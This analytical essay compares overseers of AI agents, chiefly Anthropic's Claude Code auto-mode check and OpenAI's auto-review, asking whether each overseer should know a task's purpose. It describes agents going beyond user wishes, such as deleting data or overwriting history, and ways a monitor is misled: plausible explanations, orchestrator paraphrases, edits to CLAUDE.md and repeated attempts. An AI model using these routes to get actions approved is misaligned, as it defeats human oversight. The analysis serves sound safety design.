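By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an AI check that can decide for them.

The check receives the user's messages, including the request, and the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't receive the results from the agent's tools or the agent's explanations for its actions.

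The check's first stage gives a fast yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
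|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Perhaps reasoning gave the check more chances to justify a dangerous action. But the first stage also had instructions to lean towards blocking, which alone could explain the difference.

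### When an agent's words pass for the user's

In a subagent's session, the instruction from the main agent, or *orchestrator*, appears where the user's message would normally be. A check limited to this session would mistake the orchestrator's instruction for the user's.

Suppose a user asks for a project to be tidied up, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete an old database. The deletion looks fully authorised to the subagent's check. Anthropic therefore runs a check at the handoff, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user said. Another check reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes, in case something the subagent read while working misdirected it.

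A careless paraphrase by the orchestrator has the same effect as a dishonest one. A subtask overseer who learns the purpose from the AI system that divided the work is in the same position as the subagent's check.

According to Anthropic's guide to configuring the check, it ignores permission rules in a project's own settings files so that a project from elsewhere can't supply its own permissions. But the check does read CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that users often keep in the project. Anyone who can edit that file can influence what the check treats as the user's wishes.

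A statement can also disappear by accident. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the check will treat this as a limit. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the user needs to guarantee.

### Excuses that fit the purpose

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the tool results, the check did worse on the overeager cases. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to frame the decision.

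Also removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, so the size of the differences is unclear.

This comes close to a direct test of telling an overseer the purpose. Knowing the request led to more misses, whereas knowing the purpose in the hospital example led to fewer. The criteria probably explain the difference. Claude Code's check already has more than twenty rules about dangerous actions, so a user's request will often give the overseer a reason to allow something that a rule would block. The hospital's criteria leave out the danger altogether, so knowing the purpose gives the overseer a reason to object. Knowing the purpose can therefore make an overseer stricter or more lenient, depending on what the criteria already forbid.

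Explanations can sway an overseer even without mentioning a purpose. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 AI judges images and asked whether proposed answers to questions about them were correct. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average without an explanation, but only 29.7% with a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers in general, but didn't clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a principal who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the judges' greater leniency.

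Arguments designed to persuade worked no better than ordinary justifications. Empty text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so the specific support for an answer seems to have swayed them. However, two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

The system that wrote the deletion script can offer a plausible reason for it whether or not the overseer knows the hospital's purpose, which weakens the case for hiding that purpose. An overseer who knows the purpose can at least check the reason against it. Hiding the system's explanation removes that reason and still leaves the overseer with the hospital's own statement of its purpose.

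OpenAI shows more to the reviewer in its coding tool, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, actions and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager cases. That figure isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's check caught, because Anthropic used real cases. The paper also reports cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

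An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic tested both tools against attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With neither check in use, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the underlying models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a check should read explanations.

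### The right part of the record

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) found that AI monitors often did better when they saw less of an agent's reasoning and actions. The relevance of the information also matters. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source document kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Placing the right document among ten irrelevant ones reduced the share of errors found by two to five percentage points.

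After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. For commands that might destroy unsaved work, Claude Code looks up the state of the repository itself, so the check doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

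The hospital could likewise let the overseer check the hospital's own schedule to see whether the new system is live, instead of trusting a comment in the deletion script that says it is.

### A request mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

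This happened without anyone deceiving the check. The user's words were genuine, and the agent's explanations were hidden from the check. Its instructions even required it to assess whether the user had authorised an action, not just whether the action served the user's goal. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Anthropic says its current rules let a user lift a block only by describing the risky step precisely, for example by saying which branch's history the agent may overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, and if the user has set a condition, the agent's belief that the condition is met doesn't count. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says. OpenAI similarly limits a user's override to one retry of the exact action, and its reviewer can still refuse the retry.

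In a later test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the check stopped 89%. But the commands were unrelated to the work in the sessions, so the test is probably weak evidence about cases where a real request seems to authorize a dangerous action.

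The hospital can separate purpose from permission by giving overseers one list of what the move must protect and another of the risky changes the hospital has authorised. An overseer could then object to anything that threatens access to records, but could approve switching off passwords only if that change was on the second list. This extends the rule that overseers may use the purpose to support an objection but never to excuse a failed criterion.

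The two lists would not solve the problem of the misleading note on the deletion script. The script doesn't fail any criterion, and the note works by leading the overseer to drop an objection. The hospital would still have to keep the note from the overseer or give the overseer an independent way to check it.

### One misled overseer among 1,111

A small increase in risk for each overseer can become a large one across a big project. Suppose one overseer at the top of a task has ten below it, each of those has ten more, and each of those has another ten. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 overseers. If something misleads each one with probability *p*, and they err independently, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

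1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1,111</sup>

Suppose the chance *p* that an overseer is misled is 0.1% for blind overseers and 0.3% for informed ones. The chance that at least one is misled rises from 67% to 96%, and the average number of misled overseers rises from 1.1 to 3.3. These rates are invented, because the experiments with suggestions and explanations didn't measure the effect of a true statement of purpose.

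The 96% may also overstate the risk, because an overseer who is misled into approving a sound piece does no damage. If only 11 of the 1,111 pieces contain something harmful, the chance that a misled overseer lets at least one through rises from 1.1% to 3.3%. For one particular deletion script, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

One misled overseer matters most when its approval is enough to cause irreversible harm. Approving the deletion script could do this if the script destroys the only copies of the records, whereas someone can correct a badly formatted report later. The overseer's position also matters, because a mistake at the bottom of the tree may affect one piece, but a misled overseer near the top can approve a faulty plan for hundreds. An overseer who passes misleading text upwards can also mislead others, which is the danger that low-bandwidth oversight is meant to limit.

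Copies of one AI model don't err independently. If the same text misleads either all of them or none, the chance of any wrong approval is only 0.3%, but when it happens, all 1,111 overseers approve wrongly. The average number of wrong approvals is still 3.3. Identical overseers are safer than independent ones when a single wrong approval is enough for disaster, but more dangerous when the harm requires many.

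An overseer is more likely to be misled if the system it oversees can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of misleading an informed overseer, 100 attempts have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% for a blind overseer. With only 20 attempts, the chance for the informed overseer falls to 6%, which is a good reason to limit retries. Anthropic's check stops the agent and brings in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

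The hospital has to weigh these risks against the honest faults that informed overseers would catch. If 2% of the 1,111 pieces contain a fault that the criteria don't cover, and knowing the purpose lets overseers notice 75% of these, they would catch about 17 more faults. Even if every piece came with an attempt to mislead its overseer, the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would add only about two wrong approvals. But a hostile system would concentrate on the pieces where a wrong approval does the most harm, whereas honest faults can turn up anywhere.

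For those few pieces, the hospital could require approval from both a blind and an informed overseer. If their errors were independent, the chance of misleading both would be 0.1% × 0.3%, or three in a million. If both read the same persuasive note, the real chance could be much higher, so neither should see the overseen system's explanation before giving a verdict.

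## What it costs to tell every overseer

If the principal tells all 1,111 overseers in that tree what the task is for, they will spend about 12 hours in total reading the explanation. Trees of this size are already realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

Suppose the statement of purpose runs to 150 words, about three times the length of the hospital's. The overseers then read

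1,111 × 150 = 166,650 words

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, each overseer needs 38 seconds, and all of them together need 700 minutes, or just under 12 hours. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which would put the total between 9 and 16 hours.

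If each overseer instead reads a 50,000-word record of the work, the reading takes about 3,900 hours in total, roughly two years of full-time work for one person. This is probably an underestimate, because code and logs take longer to read than ordinary prose.

Twelve hours of reading is well worth spending if knowing the purpose helps as much as its advocates hope. In the earlier example, informed overseers in a tree this size caught about 17 extra faults, or one for every 42 minutes of reading. Dealing with false alarms could easily take longer. About 1,090 of the pieces are sound, so if informed overseers reject one more sound piece in every hundred, somebody has to deal with 11 extra objections. At an hour each, that takes about as long as the reading. At ten extra rejections per hundred, as in the deletion-script example, it takes 109 hours.

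### How the cost grows

If *n* overseers each read the same *w*-word statement, they read *nw* words in total, so ten times as many overseers do ten times as much reading.

The total grows faster if every level has its own statement and each overseer reads all of them from the top down to its own level. The top overseer reads one statement, the ten below it read two each, and so on:

(1 × 1) + (10 × 2) + (100 × 3) + (1,000 × 4) = 4,321 statements

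Another level would add 10,000 overseers who read five statements each. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of *n*, so the total grows roughly as *n* log *n*.

If each of *n* overseers reads a summary of every other overseer's piece, they do *n*(*n* − 1) readings in total, which grows with the square of *n*.

| What each overseer reads, at 150 words an item | 1,111 overseers | 11,111 overseers | Increase |
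|---|---|---|---|
| One statement of purpose | 12 hours | 117 hours | 10 times |
| Every statement down to its own level | 45 hours | 571 hours | 12.6 times |
| A summary of every other piece | 13,000 hours | 1.3 million hours | 100 times |

The record grows with the number of pieces, like the last row, although its 50,000 words look like a fixed amount. It has only 45 words for each of the 1,111 pieces, so a task with ten times as many pieces would probably leave a record ten times as long.

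Some of the partial designs would take less time. For example, telling the purpose only to the 111 overseers above the bottom level would take about 70 minutes of reading.

### What AI overseers cost

The principal pays for an AI overseer's reading by the *token*, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give the same standard prices for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Three words make roughly four tokens, though Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more for the same text. With the full 35% added, the 150-word statement takes about 270 tokens and the 50,000-word record about 90,000.

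Both companies charge much less when many requests begin with exactly the same text, called a *prefix*. They store the model's calculations for the prefix the first time and reuse them. With Fable 5.2, a reused prefix is billed at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the usual price.

| What each of the 1,111 overseers reads | People | Fable 5.2 at full price | Fable 5.2 with a shared prefix |
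|---|---|---|---|
| 150-word statement | 12 hours | $2.40 | $0.06 |
| 50,000-word record | 3,900 hours | $800 | $21 |

Getting the lowest prices takes some planning. For Fable 5.2, the shared prefix must be at least 512 tokens long, so the statement has to be combined with other instructions that every overseer receives. The stored text also becomes available only once the first response has started. If all 1,111 overseers start reading the record at the same moment, storing it costs $10 per million tokens for each request, for a total of about $1,000. If overseers receive the purpose only after a first verdict, it can't be part of the shared prefix, because a different piece of work comes before it each time.

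An overseer that runs tests or looks things up takes several steps, and at each one the model has to read everything so far. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the amount of reading. Under that formula, one agent that takes 100 equally long steps reads 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 earlier steps, while ten agents that take ten steps each read only 450 in total. Giving each of the ten a statement of purpose as long as one step adds 100, because each agent reads it ten times. Giving each the record of the other 90 steps instead adds 9,000, so the ten agents together read nearly twice as much as the single agent.

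Thinking about the purpose costs more than reading it. If each overseer writes an extra 500 tokens of reasoning about the emergency department, the hospital pays about $22. That is still trivial for a hospital, so price is a poor reason to withhold the purpose from AI overseers.

### Long inputs and rival statements

Accuracy is a better reason to keep the input short. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed.

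In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that length did little harm when models only had to look up a fact. Five small models had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." One still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

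These models were much weaker than those a hospital would use today, and the task needed no reasoning. Liu also found that blank space alone could hurt performance on exam questions, so both studies may be right.

The record of a hospital's move is likely to contain many conflicting statements, such as an early plan that puts the launch on Monday and a later one that puts it on Wednesday. A short statement of purpose need not contain any. Caldwell and colleagues draw a similar distinction on price. The full record is the most expensive of their five levels of context, while the user's request adds a single message.

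Some models lose much more accuracy on long inputs than others. When Xu lengthened sessions from 2 turns to 64, two of seven older monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved. The monitors' results on short sessions didn't predict which ones would lose accuracy, so a principal has to test an overseer on inputs as long as the real ones.

### People run short of attention

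Human overseers may need to read the statement only once. If each person checks 50 pieces, 23 people can cover the whole tree, and reading the statement will take them about 15 minutes in total. But they have to apply it to each of the 1,111 pieces. Spending an extra minute per piece asking how it could affect the emergency department adds 18.5 hours, and people may have little attention left by their fiftieth piece.

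In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence of this kind of decline. Each of its 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. They stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands and did just as well in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed.

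Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures in the fall from 17% to 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single step. This is weak evidence that people judge better when they can see the whole task. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, while most single steps are probably harmless. Users also normally know the purpose in both cases, since they asked for the work.

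The experiment with paid testers doesn't test the effect of knowing the purpose either. Anthropic didn't tell one group more about the purpose than another, and the dangerous commands had nothing to do with the work in the sessions. A proper test would involve explaining the purpose to half the testers and then showing all of them a command that looks routine to anyone who doesn't know the purpose, like the hospital's deletion script.

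The results suggest that a principal should ask people fewer, larger questions. The hospital could have AI overseers check the thousand smallest pieces and reserve its staff for checking how the pieces fit together.

### When the purpose changes

Every new version of the purpose takes another 12 hours of reading if everyone has to read it again. Working out which earlier verdicts still stand may take longer. Suppose overseers have approved 600 pieces when the hospital decides that outpatient clinics must keep access to the records too. Rechecking those approvals at five minutes each would take 50 hours.

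AI overseers can redo the whole review. If each one reads 5,000 tokens of work and writes 1,000 tokens in reply, a new verdict costs 8 cents, and all 1,111 cost about $89.

The hospital doesn't need to tell blind overseers about its new purpose, but it still has to turn that purpose into criteria and decide which pieces they apply to. An informed overseer could do some of that work for its own piece.

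If the statement of purpose given to AI overseers needs correcting, replacing it is safer than adding a correction at the end of the shared text. Adding a correction at the end avoids paying to store the text again from the point of the change, but every overseer then reads two rival statements of the purpose, much like the rival codes that confused Liu's models. Storing even the 50,000-word record again costs only 90 cents.

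The hospital can avoid some of these changes by keeping dates out of the statement. If the supplier postpones the launch by a week, emergency staff still need to be able to open every record throughout the move.

### Keeping the purpose secret

Telling more people increases the chance of a leak. If each person who knows the purpose has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is 10.5% with 1,111 people and 1.1% with 111. A company planning a takeover might accept some missed errors to lower that risk.

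AI overseers create different risks. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers can arrange otherwise. OpenAI says stored prefixes could let someone submit a guess at another user's text and learn from the response whether the system has already stored it. The guess must match the whole prefix, which is at least 1,024 tokens long on OpenAI's recent models, so the risk is greatest when everything except the secret is standard wording. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys for different customers or users to prevent this.

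An overseer can also give the secret away in its verdict. If it rejects a spreadsheet "because our bid depends on this figure", whoever corrects the spreadsheet will learn about the bid.

### Testing overseers on more kinds of input

An overseer who is told a different purpose with each task also needs more testing. Suppose a company checks 20 kinds of subtask and wants 200 test cases for each. It needs 4,000 cases for overseers who aren't told the purpose. If it has 50 different tasks and tests every kind of subtask with every purpose, it needs 200,000 cases.

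Testing a sample of the combinations might be enough, but too small a sample could mislead, because good performance on one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. In one of Xu's results, GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties at spotting leaked data when instructed to compare two runs of a request. It scored 50%, no better than chance, when it had to compare two runs to tell whether an assistant was just agreeing with the user.

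### Questions and rework

Leaving overseers unaware of the purpose can also take time, because they may have to ask about it. If each question takes 15 minutes to answer, 47 questions take as long as having everyone read the statement. Telling everyone therefore makes up for the reading time if it prevents one question for every 24 overseers. The time saved may also be more valuable, because questions go to the few people who know the whole task, while the reading is spread over everyone.

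Some delays in divided work have causes other than missing information. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues split arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks into small pieces. People took longer to complete all the pieces than to complete the undivided tasks, but the results were better.

An overseer who doesn't know the purpose and doesn't ask may cause rework instead. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the first error in an AI agent's run tends to come early, and that accuracy never recovers. Each later step can look normal on its own, so the error may go unnoticed until the whole task fails. The paper concludes that checking individual steps would probably catch failures much earlier and more cheaply. An uninformed overseer who approves an early error loses that advantage, and the hospital may have to redo all the work that depends on the faulty step.

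Yuan and colleagues tested AI agents that couldn't look up results from other parts of a divided task. On everyday tasks, the average score fell from 71.8 to 66.2 and the agents read 28% more tokens. On research tasks, the score fell from 55.2 to 53.5 and they read 47% more. These agents were workers, and they lacked other agents' findings rather than the purpose. For the hospital's overseers, the closest equivalent is being unable to look up the date the new system goes live, which a statement of purpose wouldn't tell them.
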